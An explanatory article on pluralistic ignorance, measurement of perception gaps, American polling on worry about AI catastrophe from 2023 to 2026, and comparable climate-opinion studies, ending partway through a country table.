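# Pluralistic ignorance about how many others worry about AI catastrophe

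## What pluralistic ignorance is and how it is measured

Pluralistic ignorance is a shared error in which the members of a group misjudge how common a view or behaviour is among them. Social psychologists named it in 1931, and researchers have since found it among prison guards, students and company directors. It became widely known through climate change. *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) cites a study of 125 nations in which 69% of people would give part of their income to fight climate change but believed far fewer others would.

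The same error may exist for AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a disaster of similar scale caused by AI. Suppose a woman at a family dinner worries about it. When the talk turns to a chatbot that helped a nephew with his homework, nobody seems uneasy, so she assumes her worry is unusual and says nothing. She may be right, but if three of the other five guests share the worry and have kept quiet for the same reason, then four people have misjudged how common it is at the table, and each one's silence has helped mislead the others. Climate research gives some reason to expect this, since people who underestimated others' concern also talked about the subject less, as Isenberg and Brauer (2024) note. Whether it holds for AI depends on whether people who worry about AI catastrophe underestimate how many others do, and whether learning the true figure makes them more willing to speak.

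Both depend on distinguishing two kinds of belief. A first-order belief is what a person thinks about an issue, such as whether AI could threaten humanity. A second-order belief is what a person thinks other people believe. The woman at dinner has the first-order belief that AI is dangerous and the second-order belief that her relatives disagree. Pluralistic ignorance is an error in second-order beliefs only, so a group can be wrong about how many of its members fear AI whether or not the fear is justified.

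### Fraternities, a village and a drinking campus

The idea goes back to the psychologist Floyd Allport, who wrote in 1924 of an "illusion of universality of opinions". Allport argued that people need to know what their peers habitually feel and do, but have to infer it from scraps of evidence that may mislead them. He and a student, Daniel Katz, introduced the term "pluralistic ignorance" in their 1931 study of students at Syracuse University. Most of the White fraternity members they surveyed did not object to admitting Black students but thought their fellow members did, and most voted against admission.

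At about the same time, Richard Schanck, who also worked with Allport, studied a small, isolated village with a strong Methodist presence. Simply Psychology's *Pluralistic Ignorance* gives the village's pseudonym as Elm Hollow and describes the church's bans on card-playing and dancing. Many residents privately disapproved of the bans but kept observing them in public because each assumed that most of the neighbours believed in them. Schanck partly blamed one unusually devout and vocal villager.

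A modern example is a set of studies on alcohol at Princeton University that Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published in 1993. McRaney (2014) paraphrases their two basic questions as how comfortable the student was with the drinking culture at Princeton and how comfortable the average student was. Students answered on an eleven-point scale. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a project that rebuilds classic experiments to test language models, lists samples of 132, 242 and 94 students and records that the researchers varied the order of the questions. Order can affect the answers because a student who has just rated herself may rate the average student in contrast to herself.

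The average student's comfort is the average of all the students' comfort, so if students had judged one another correctly, the two average ratings would have matched, apart from chance. Instead, Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, report that students in the 1993 work rated themselves as less comfortable than the average student and less comfortable than their own friends. They also overestimated how much their peers agreed with one another. So to a student with misgivings, nearly all the others seemed comfortable.

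Prentice and Miller then studied the effects of this mistake. Princeton had banned beer kegs in 1991, and students and alumni protested. Most students said they minded the ban less than others did. The more out of step students felt, the less they wanted to return for reunions, even though they were wrong about what the majority thought. In a separate study, male students' private attitudes moved over some months toward the position they had wrongly attributed to the average student, while women's attitudes did not. This shift complicates measurement because a gap between private and perceived opinion can close either when people learn the truth or when they adopt the view they wrongly attributed to others. Researchers can tell which has happened only by tracking both kinds of belief over time.

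### How strict a definition

Bjerring, Hansen and Pedersen point out in *On the rationality of pluralistic ignorance* that researchers have not settled on one definition. Prentice and Miller described a psychological state in which a person believes that her private attitudes differ from other people's, even though her public behaviour is the same as theirs. Bjerring and colleagues propose a stricter definition, in which everyone acts against their private belief but takes the others' actions as sincere. Miller's later review, *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), treats the error as a property of groups, so it requires a shared, systematic misjudgment rather than one person's mistake about her peers.

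Opinion surveys fit Miller's broad sense best, because they record what people believe and what they think others believe, but not how people behave around others. A survey could therefore show that people underestimate how many others worry about AI catastrophe without showing that anyone hides their worry. In a mathematical model by Gavrilets and colleagues, pluralistic ignorance arises without silence or deception, because private attitudes change faster than people's beliefs about one another's attitudes. This could be happening with AI, since opinion about it is still new.

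### The perception gap

To put a number on the error, researchers ask each person whether she holds the view and what share of the group she thinks holds it. Then:

perception gap = mean estimated share − actual share

The result is in percentage points. A negative gap means people underestimate how common the view is, and a positive gap means they overestimate it.

Imagine that five people stand in for a whole town. A researcher asks each of them, "Do you worry that AI could cause human extinction?" and then, "What percentage of people in this town worry that AI could cause human extinction?" Three say they worry, so the actual share is 60%. The table gives three sets of guesses they might make.

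| Respondent | Worried? | Guess, case A | Guess, case B | Guess, case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | 50 | 74 | 41 |
| Ben | Yes | 45 | 69 | 36 |
| Carla | Yes | 40 | 64 | 31 |
| Dev | No | 25 | 49 | 39 |
| Ema | No | 20 | 44 | 33 |
| Mean guess | | 36 | 60 | 36 |
| Perception gap | | −24 | 0 | −24 |
| Worried people's mean guess minus unworried people's | | 22.5 | 22.5 | 0 |

In case A, the guesses add up to 180, so their mean is 36 and the gap is 36 − 60 = −24 points. Most of the town worries, but people guess on average that only about a third does. All five guess too low, so it makes sense to call the error shared. The mean would also be 36 if three people correctly guessed 60 and two guessed zero, but calling the error shared would then be a stretch. A careful study therefore reports the spread of the guesses as well as their mean.

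### Why false consensus does not rule it out

The false consensus effect is the tendency of people who hold a view to give higher estimates of its popularity than people who do not. Lee Ross and colleagues demonstrated it in 1977 with 504 Stanford undergraduates, who made a choice and then estimated what percentage of their peers would choose the same. In one part, they chose whether to agree to wear a sandwich board. Students on each side gave higher estimates for their own choice than students on the other side gave for it. This effect seems at first to conflict with pluralistic ignorance, in which a majority can think it is a minority.

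*A century of pluralistic ignorance* explains that false consensus is a correlation between people's own views and their estimates, whereas pluralistic ignorance is a difference between two means. Simply Psychology's description of false consensus as the "mirror image" of pluralistic ignorance is therefore misleading, though it grants that both can occur around the same norm. Both are present in case A. Worried people guess 45 on average and unworried people 22.5, as the false consensus effect predicts (the correlation between own view and guess is about 0.95), but even the worried guess 15 points too low. Case B adds 24 points to every guess, which removes the gap between the two means and leaves the correlation unchanged, while case C has the gap without the correlation.

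Simple algebra shows how large a gap projection alone could produce. Let p be the share of people who worry. Suppose each worried person's guess lies a fraction w of the way from the true share up to 100%, and each unworried person's guess lies a fraction u of the way from the true share down to zero. The perception gap, as a fraction, is then p(1 − p)(w − u). When both groups project equally strongly, w equals u and the errors cancel, as in case B, where both fractions are 0.225. When they project unequally, some gap remains, but it stays modest because p(1 − p) is never more than a quarter. With 60% of people worried, projection alone would produce the −24 points of case A only if every worried person guessed exactly right and every unworried person thought that nobody worried. Large gaps therefore generally need a cause that pushes both groups' guesses in the same direction.

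If worried people in a survey about AI give higher estimates of how many others worry than unworried people do, that difference neither shows nor rules out pluralistic ignorance. Without the actual share of people who worry, we can't tell how far the estimates are from it.

### What a sound measurement needs

The questions about people's own views and about others' views should use the same words, so that a difference in wording cannot explain a gap between the answers. H. Wesley Perkins and Alan Berkowitz did this in a 1986 study of campus drinking, which Schroeder and Prentice summarise. Students read five statements and picked the one closest to their own feelings, then the one closest to the general campus attitude. Almost two thirds picked a moderate statement for themselves, that getting drunk occasionally is acceptable if it does not interfere with grades or responsibilities, and fewer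 than 20% picked either of two more permissive statements. Over 60% picked one of those two for the campus attitude.

Surveys about AI can easily show a false gap if they measure people's own worry and their estimates of others' worry differently. Suppose 60% of a population is at least somewhat worried about extinction, including 25% who are very worried. If a researcher counts everyone with any worry but asks how many others are "seriously worried", respondents may accurately answer 25%, and the researcher would report a gap of −35 points. Asking how many people *talk* about the danger would cause a similar problem. Schroeder and Prentice separate what students approve of from what they do, and people can likewise judge correctly that few of their acquaintances mention AI catastrophe while misjudging how many worry about it.

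Even with matched wording, the size of a reported gap can be ambiguous unless it is given in percentage points. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *What If Most Americans Are Pro-Diversity After All?* (2025) describes studies in which about 60 to 80% of people agreed with pro-diversity statements and estimated that about 40 to 60% of Americans would. It puts the average difference at about 30%. The midpoints of those ranges are only 20 points apart, so the figure may be a relative one, since 20 is a little under 30% of 70.

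Respondents also need to know whose views they are estimating, and the actual share has to come from that same group. A 2019 poll reported in Nautilus' *This Psychological Concept Could Be Shaping the Presidential Election* (2020) found that 74% of Democrats would be comfortable with a female president, while 33% thought that their neighbours would be. The difference of −41 points doesn't measure the perception gap, partly because a Democrat's neighbours include Republicans, who may have been less comfortable, so some of the pessimism could have been accurate. The 33% is also the share of Democrats who gave a certain answer about their neighbours, while a perception gap requires the average of everyone's estimates. If every Democrat had estimated that 45% of their neighbours were comfortable, a yes-or-no question about whether most neighbours were comfortable would have produced a figure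 of 0%. Asking about "other people" or "society" in a question about AI also makes it hard to compare estimates with the right group, since one respondent will think of colleagues and another of the whole country.

Researchers estimate the actual share from a sample, and Reed College's *Pluralistic Ignorance* notes that the sample must precisely represent the group of interest. Surveys about AI tend to attract people who already care about AI, which can greatly change the measured gap. In case A, suppose worried people are so keen to answer that they make up 80% of the sample, and each camp guesses as before. The mean guess rises slightly, to 40.5%, because worried people guess higher, but the measured share of worried people rises much more, to 80%. The gap grows from −24 to −39.5 points even though nobody in the town has changed their beliefs.

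Respondents may put little effort into guessing other people's opinions because they lose nothing by being wrong. Someone who has never thought about the question may write 50 and move on. If the true share is 70%, and half the sample knows this while the other half writes 50 out of indifference, the mean guess is 60% and the survey shows a gap of −10 points that reflects indifference more than mistaken belief. Others may give a low number to complain that nobody cares. Paying people for accurate guesses gives them a reason to think and to report what they really expect, so a study that pays deserves more trust than one that does not, other things being equal.

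Payment does not help with the first-order question, because nobody can check whether a person is truly worried. People may misreport their own views too. A student may tell a researcher that she is less comfortable with drinking than she really is, and a respondent may claim to worry about AI because it sounds thoughtful. Either answer would widen the apparent gap even if nobody misjudged others. Simply Psychology, drawing on a review by Sargent and Newman, notes that most of the evidence for pluralistic ignorance comes from surveys taken at a single moment, which cannot rule this out. Anonymous answers reduce the risk but do not remove it.

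## How many people worry about AI catastrophe

In September 2026, roughly three in four American adults told pollsters they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. Quinnipiac University asked them, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" (quoted in Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). In the results, published on September 30 as *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

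Adding the two concerned groups gives 73%, while another American poll from the same year gives a figure as low as 6%. These figures don't contradict each other, because pollsters have measured four different things: unease about AI in general, concern about extinction, belief that extinction is likely, and the priority people give to AI compared with other problems. The 73% figure is therefore only one possible benchmark for testing whether people underestimate one another's worry. The same person can count as worried on some of these measures and not others. For example, a nurse who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may be very concerned about it, but call it unlikely when a pollster asks and vote based on hospital funding.

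### Unease about AI in general

Most Americans feel uneasy about AI, though the share depends on whether the pollster offers a middle answer. Roser reports that in a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that, of 1,330 citizens surveyed in February and March, 42% expected AI to affect the United States negatively over the next ten years, 17% positively, and 32% equally in both directions.

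Other polls gave people less room to answer neutrally. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% thought the reverse. The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in which 57% thought the costs of AI outweigh the benefits and 34% thought the opposite.

Among people who took a side, the negative share was 85% for Pew and 71% for Annenberg, but 61% for Quinnipiac and 63% for NBC. So a middle answer seems to draw away more of the mildly positive people than of the mildly negative ones, although the questions also differ in other ways. Strong feelings are also mostly negative. Roser notes that in an October 2026 Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

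Polls get steadier results when they ask about the speed of AI development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), from February, found that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. Eight months later, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC got 64% for "too fast", 27% for "about right" and 8% for "too slow", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About eight in ten adults in that poll also thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That question comes closer to measuring worry about catastrophe, but a person can want humans in charge of hiring or weapons without ever having thought about extinction.

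Roser's title is accurate for AI in general, but a narrower question can reverse the result. *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), by the University of Wisconsin–Madison research group SCIMEP, found that 45.4% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology will make life better for the average person, while 34.9% agreed that it will make life worse. Even so, 69.5% of Americans expected harmful unintended outcomes.

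These figures don't measure worry about catastrophe, since most of the unease has other causes. In the spring of 2026, the pollster YouGov asked 1,099 American citizens about fifteen possible harms of AI. YouGov (2026) found that 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes and 37% about AI reinforcing social biases, the lowest share for any of the fifteen. In the same survey, 18% were very concerned about AI ending the human race. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the AP interviewed for its story, mentioned the film *Terminator* but was mainly concerned that self-driving trucks would take his job.

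### Concern about extinction

Since 2023, YouGov has been asking people how concerned they are, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Between March 31 and April 2, 2026, 18% were very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned, 22% not very concerned and 16% not at all concerned, while 18% were not sure. In total, 45% were very or somewhat concerned, 28 points below Quinnipiac's figure from six months later.

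Part of the difference probably comes from the wording. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" humanity's survival, while YouGov asked about the end of humanity, which is a stronger claim because people can survive a threat. YouGov also offered "not sure" as an answer. Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion, so some people who would have chosen "not sure" in YouGov's poll may have told Quinnipiac they were somewhat concerned. Among people who gave an opinion, the shares are roughly 54% for YouGov and 74% for Quinnipiac, which narrows the difference to 20 points.

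Some of the remainder may be a real change in opinion. Quinnipiac linked its poll to recent warnings about rogue AI agents, meaning AI systems that act on their own against people's wishes. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, also reports that in that September a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading companies to slow down together. The polls also used different methods, with Quinnipiac telephoning people and YouGov using a web form. To separate these explanations, a pollster would have to give each wording to a random half of one sample in the same week.

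The answer options also matter. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025), 69% of 1,509 adults surveyed in summer 2025 were concerned about "AI dominating humans". They could answer "extremely", "very", "somewhat" or "not at all" concerned, so anyone with a slight worry had to pick one of the three answers that counted as concern. YouGov's scale includes a mild negative, "not very concerned". If everyone who chose it in April 2026 had picked "somewhat concerned" instead, YouGov's total would have been 67% rather than 45%.

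Naming a particular danger also seems to raise concern about it. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 citizens about the end of the human race before mentioning any cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. It then named nine possible causes, and concern about nuclear weapons alone reached 66%. The higher figure makes little logical sense, because anyone who fears extinction by nuclear war fears extinction. YouGov noted this and called it an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it. Another YouGov survey may show the same effect for AI, since only 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race.

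In the 2023 survey, a quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, compared with 46% for AI. The high figure for aliens suggests that many of the people who said they were "somewhat concerned" about AI would never have raised the subject themselves.

However, YouGov had also found 46% concerned in a poll of 20,810 adults earlier that month, when it asked the questions in a different order. In that poll, it first asked about a pause in AI development and mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have frightened people. So in the second poll, YouGov moved the pause question later and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. YouGov also tested three wordings of the pause question on random groups, and support for a pause stayed between 57% and 61%.

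It is less clear what people imagine when they say they are concerned. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so, while 2% volunteered that there would be no harm and 12% had no opinion. The 73% who are concerned about human survival therefore probably include many who are thinking mainly of terrorists or hostile governments using AI. But the question made people choose, and many may fear both, so more than a third of Americans may fear AI acting on its own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

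### How likely people think extinction is

Fewer people think that extinction is likely than are concerned about it. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, and 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A Politico poll of over 2,000 adults that September seems to conflict with this result. Landymore reports that about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17% who were "almost certain". Another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

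Both results make sense if many people believe in a modest but real risk. In June 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 adults for actual percentages and adjusted the results statistically to match the population. It estimated that the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 15% (Rethink Priorities, 2023). Someone who believes that could fairly call the chance moderate rather than likely, and could also be very concerned, because a 15% chance of losing everyone is terrible. Landymore's headline that most Americans are "terrified" goes further than the poll, because people can think something has a moderate chance of happening without fearing it.

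Answers varied widely around the median. The mean was 26% because a minority gave very high figures, while the most common answer was about 1%. An estimated 13% of adults would have answered exactly zero. Rethink Priorities warned that people may not clearly understand what different probabilities imply, and that the way a pollster asks the question could change the answers substantially.

Two surveys that Rethink Priorities ran two months apart show how widely measures of concern can differ. In June 2023, an estimated 59% of Americans agreed, and 26% disagreed, with a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The statement came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and many prominent AI researchers and executives had signed it. In the April survey, however, an estimated 66% thought extinction from AI "not at all likely".

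The 59% and the 66% could both accurately describe the same public, for several reasons. The April survey used verbal categories and nearer dates, so people who thought the risk was 1% may well have chosen "not at all likely". People can also support precautions against something they don't expect, as they do when they insure a house against fire. And it is easy to agree with a statement with famous signatories and no specific demands.

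### Where AI ranks among other worries

Far fewer people name AI as a concern when they have to choose among problems. Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll named it as one of their top two issues. According to Jain, 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top issues. Since 27% thought extinction likely, only about 2% both thought so and ranked AI as a top issue. The other 4% who ranked AI as a top issue did not call extinction likely, and were presumably thinking of jobs or something else.

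A top-two list can't show that the 25% "don't care", as Jain's title concludes. A voter who can't pay her rent may name housing and health care and still worry a lot about AI. The 6% does show low salience, meaning that AI occupies people's minds much less than other issues do. Rethink Priorities similarly estimated in 2023 that 68% of adults worried at most "only a little bit" about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. Salience may be rising, though. Gizmodo describes a poll in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance but had risen more than any other.

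People also rank AI fairly low among possible causes of extinction. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 citizens to pick up to three causes they thought most likely to end humanity. Nuclear war led with 55%, followed by climate change at 34%, a pandemic at 26% and an asteroid at 22%. Robots and AI came fifth with 16%. Two months earlier, in another YouGov survey that didn't make respondents choose between dangers, 43% were very or somewhat concerned about AI causing extinction.

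If someone is somewhat concerned about AI but thinks about it only twice a year, that is enough to explain why he never brings it up, whether or not he misjudges how concerned his neighbours are. The share of people who worry enough to want to talk about it is probably well below 73%, and none of these polls measured it.

### Random samples and opt-in panels

Roser used only surveys with random samples. Quinnipiac dials randomly generated phone numbers, and the other four pollsters, Pew, Gallup, Annenberg and Ipsos, recruit their panels mostly by writing to randomly selected addresses. YouGov draws on an opt-in panel, which anyone can join, and Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, an online pool of survey takers. Both then weight or model the answers to match the population, but that can't fully correct for people who answer carelessly or as a joke. In an example Roser gives, 20%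 of Americans under 30 agreed in an opt-in poll that the Holocaust is a myth, whereas Pew got 3% when it put the same question to its random panel.

This doesn't seem to inflate YouGov's figures much. If opt-in panels greatly exaggerated worry about AI, we might expect YouGov to find more of it than Quinnipiac, which has the better sample, but YouGov finds much less. The difference in wording could be hiding some exaggeration. Careless answers would distort small shares more than large ones, but only 3% picked a zombie apocalypse and 2% an alien invasion from YouGov's 2025 list of likely causes of extinction, so such answers probably account for only a few points of AI's 16%.

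Opt-in panel results for young people call for more caution, since the Holocaust poll was so wrong about that group. In YouGov's second survey of April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. The AP-NORC poll gives this some support, since people under 30 also expressed more concern about AI in that poll than people over 60. YouGov also found concern among 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

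All of these polls sampled Americans. A study of how people in another country judge their neighbours' worry would need that country's own figures.

### Changes since 2023 and the gap between parties

YouGov's question provides the longest record of concern about extinction. The share of respondents who were concerned was 46% in April 2023, and YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you* (2023) recorded 43% that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024. YouGov (2025) found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June. By April 2026 the share was 45%, close to its April 2023 level.

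The 2026 survey has a margin of error of 3.8 points, so two surveys of that size need to differ by about 5.4 points (3.8 times the square root of two) before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The fall to 36% and the later recovery were both larger than that, but the change from 43% to 45% was not. So concern dipped in 2024 and then returned, at least until the spring of 2026. YouGov's 46% in 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026 don't show that worry grew by more than half, because the two pollsters asked different questions.

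Concern has risen among liberals but barely changed among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Unless concern fell among everyone else, the total must have risen between the two surveys.

The size of the party gap depends on the question. YouGov (2026) found in May and June that Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to think AI was advancing too quickly. But in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from September, Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious. The table lists these and other results by date.

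| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is among the likeliest causes of extinction | Aug 2025 | 12% | 18% | YouGov |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Feb–Mar 2026 | 77% | 53% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI is advancing too quickly | May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% | YouGov |
| More concerned than excited about AI | June 2026 | 56% | 49% | Roser, from Pew |
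| At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | Sept 2026 | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | Landymore, from Politico |
| The risks of AI are very serious | Sept 2026 | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| AI is developing too fast | Oct 2026 | about 75% | about 50% | Fortune, from AP-NORC |

Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to name AI as a cause of extinction in 2025, but that may have little to do with AI, because people could pick only three causes and 56% of Democrats picked climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. The two questions about speed are more informative because they are nearly the same. The gap between the parties was 5 points in early summer and about 25 in October. Different pollsters ran the two surveys, so some of the growth could come from their methods, but the growth fits with the change among liberals.

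Democrats now worry more than Republicans about AI destroying humanity, but the parties differ much less over AI than over many other subjects. Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychological research and tools, found no statistically significant link between people's politics and their overall concern about AI. Its statistical model, which included demographic traits, explained only 8% of the variation in concern. In Politico's poll, a clear majority of each candidate's voters saw at least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity.

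### Which share to compare guesses with

Suppose a researcher asks Americans what percentage of the public is "concerned about AI catastrophe", and the average guess is 40%. Whether that is an underestimate depends on which poll is used to measure the true share. The table shows the perception gap for eight candidate polls.

| What counts as worry | Source | Actual share | Gap for a mean guess of 40% |
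|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University, Sept 2026 | 73% | −33 |
| More concerned than excited about AI | Roser, from Pew, June 2026 | 52% | −12 |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, Apr 2026 | 45% | −5 |
| Very concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University, Sept 2026 | 38% | +2 |
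| Thinks extinction from AI likely | Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% | +13 |
| Very concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, Apr 2026 | 18% | +22 |
| Names AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, Aug 2025 | 16% | +24 |
| Names AI as one of two top issues | Jain, May–June 2026 | 6% | +34 |

The same guess of 40% is 33 points too low by one standard and 34 points too high by another. A researcher could therefore find pluralistic ignorance or debunk it by choosing the first row or the last. Even within Quinnipiac's single question, 40% is about right for the share of people who are very concerned, but far too low for the share with any concern.

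Matched wording, which Perkins and Berkowitz used in their drinking study, avoids this if people estimate the share for each answer separately. If the average guesses for Quinnipiac's question were 15% "very concerned" and 25% "somewhat concerned", people would be underestimating the two groups by 23 and 10 points. If the average guess for "very concerned" were 40%, it would be nearly right, and any larger error would be in the guesses for the other answers. The researcher should also ask about people's own views in the same week as the guesses, because concern can shift by several points within a few months, as it did in the spring of 2025.

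## What climate studies found about perceived and actual concern

In 2021, about two thirds of Americans were at least somewhat worried about global warming, but Americans guessed, on average, that only 43% were worried about climate change. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) found this gap, and even larger gaps for support for climate policies, in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*. Their result raises the question of whether people also underestimate how many others worry about AI. Other researchers have found the same error about climate in many countries, ranging from a few percentage points to more than 40.

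### The 2021 study of Americans

The polling company Ipsos surveyed 6,119 adults for the study in April and May 2021. It recruited extra people from small states so that the researchers could compare states, then weighted the answers to represent the nation. Participants typed in the percentage of Americans who they thought felt at least somewhat worried about climate change. They did the same for support for four policies:

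- a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with the money used to cut other taxes
- a requirement that utilities produce all their electricity from renewable sources by 2035
- solar and wind power on public land
- a Green New Deal, which would create jobs while moving the country to clean energy within ten years

Participants did not give their own views on these questions. The researchers took the actual shares from national polls that the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication published the same year. Yale also used Ipsos and described the four policies in the same words.

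| Opinion | Actual share | Mean guess | Perception gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried | 66% | 43.3% | −22.7 |
| Supports a carbon tax | 67% | 36.6% | −30.4 |
| Supports 100% renewable electricity | 66% | 39.5% | −26.5 |
| Supports renewables on public land | 80% | 43.4% | −36.6 |
| Supports a Green New Deal | 66% | 37.9% | −28.1 |

The paper's figures for renewable electricity are inconsistent. Subtracting the share people guessed from the actual share gives a gap of 26.5 points, but the paper's 95% confidence interval for the gap is 21.9 to 23.2, which would fit an actual share of about 62%. With either figure, people underestimated the share by more than 20 points.

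Between 79% and 88% of participants guessed too low, depending on the question. Many guesses clustered around 50% and 25%, so some people probably picked a convenient number. But if everyone had defaulted to 50%, the gap for worry would have been 16 points rather than 23.

Sparkman and colleagues call this a "false social reality", in which nearly everyone in a society believes the opposite of the truth about public opinion. On average, participants thought that each of the five majority views was held by only a minority. They also write that supporters of the policies outnumber opponents two to one, while Americans perceive nearly the opposite. That comparison goes slightly beyond the data, because participants estimated only the number of supporters. Someone who guesses that 40% support a carbon tax may think that many of the others are undecided.

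Participants guessed how many people worried about "climate change", but Yale had asked about "global warming". Another national poll from early 2021 asked about "global climate change" and found 72% at least somewhat concerned. Using that figure, the gap between perceived and actual concern would be about 29 points, so the difference in wording may have made participants' error look smaller than it was.

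The policy questions have matching wording but raise a different problem. Yale's description of the Green New Deal mentions jobs, a stronger economy and better infrastructure but no costs, which may have persuaded some people to say yes. Sparkman and colleagues argue that flattering wording should raise the guesses as well as the measured support. That is true only if people realise how much such wording sways others. A participant who remembered the political fights over the Green New Deal might have guessed low and been right about how much support it would have in a real campaign.

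### Differences by party, state and news source

Party differences were small compared with the total error. Democrats, independents and Republicans all guessed on average that fewer than half of Americans held each view, and Republicans' guesses were 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats'. Republicans were also less likely to support the policies themselves, so this looks like the false consensus effect. All three groups' guesses about national support were closest to actual support among Republicans. For the carbon tax and renewables on public land, the guesses were lower than even Republicans' actual support.

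Where people lived mattered even less. In every state, residents underestimated national support for the policies by at least 20 points on average. After adjustment for several personal traits, the estimated error was 25.5 points in the states that had voted most heavily for Joe Biden in 2020 and 28.1 points in those that had voted most heavily for Donald Trump. People judged their own state no more accurately than the country on the two questions that allowed a comparison. Education also made little difference. People who had finished twelve years of school without a diploma were off by 28 points, and people with a doctorate were off by 27. Race made more of a difference, with an error of 25 points among White participants and 35 among Black participants.

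Regular followers of every type of news outlet guessed about 25 to 30 points too low. The error was somewhat smaller among people who followed public radio, major newspapers or mainstream television news, and larger among those who followed Fox News and other conservative outlets. It was also larger among followers of small left-wing outlets such as *The Nation*, so misleading coverage by conservative media doesn't fully explain the pattern. The researchers adjusted for politics and other traits, but these correlations can't show that any outlet caused the error. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026) uses the same data to test another possible cause, that people mostly know others who think as they do.

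### Belief in climate change in other countries

The American result also holds when the actual and guessed shares come from the same survey. *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2017) asked 1,815 Americans in March 2014 whether they agreed that global warming is happening, that human activity causes it, and that most scientists think so. The same people then guessed what percentage of the population would agree with each statement, so the wording and timing matched. People who agreed and people who disagreed both guessed too low on all three. The guesses also showed a false consensus effect, meaning that people who agreed with a statement guessed higher than people who disagreed.

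A survey of 1,659 people in China in February 2015 gave similar results. In it, 98% said global warming was happening, compared with 75% in the 2014 American survey. Part of this difference arises because only the American survey offered "don't know" as an answer, and the researchers counted the 10% of Americans who chose it as disagreeing. Still, a separate, unrepresentative sample of Americans thought Chinese people were less likely than Americans to accept climate science.

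The error was smaller when Mildenberger and Tingley asked about the emissions agreement that the United States and China announced in 2014. In March 2015, 64% of Americans thought that the United States would meet its goals. They guessed that 59% of Americans thought so, and everyone else guessed 40%. Weighting the two groups by size gives a mean guess of about 52%, which is still above half, and a gap of about −12 points. Only 47% thought that China would meet its goals, and they slightly overestimated how many Americans agreed.

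Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, extended the question about belief to 11 countries. In September and October 2022, they asked 3,653 people to divide 100% of their fellow citizens among five answers: that human activity is mainly responsible for climate change, that it is partly responsible, that it is not responsible, that the climate is not changing, and "don't know". They took the actual shares from a YouGov survey with the same answers from the summer of 2020. The table adds together the shares for "mainly responsible" and "partly responsible".

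| Country | Actual share | Mean guess | Perception gap | Participants who guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 88% | 67.2% | −20.8 | 58.6% |
| Poland | 82% | 62.3% | −19.7 | 66.1% |
| Mexico | 82% | 64.9% | −17.1 | 58.8% |
| Germany | 83% | 66.0% | −17.0 | 69.6% |
| Thailand | 79% | 62.6% | −16.4 | 63.1% |
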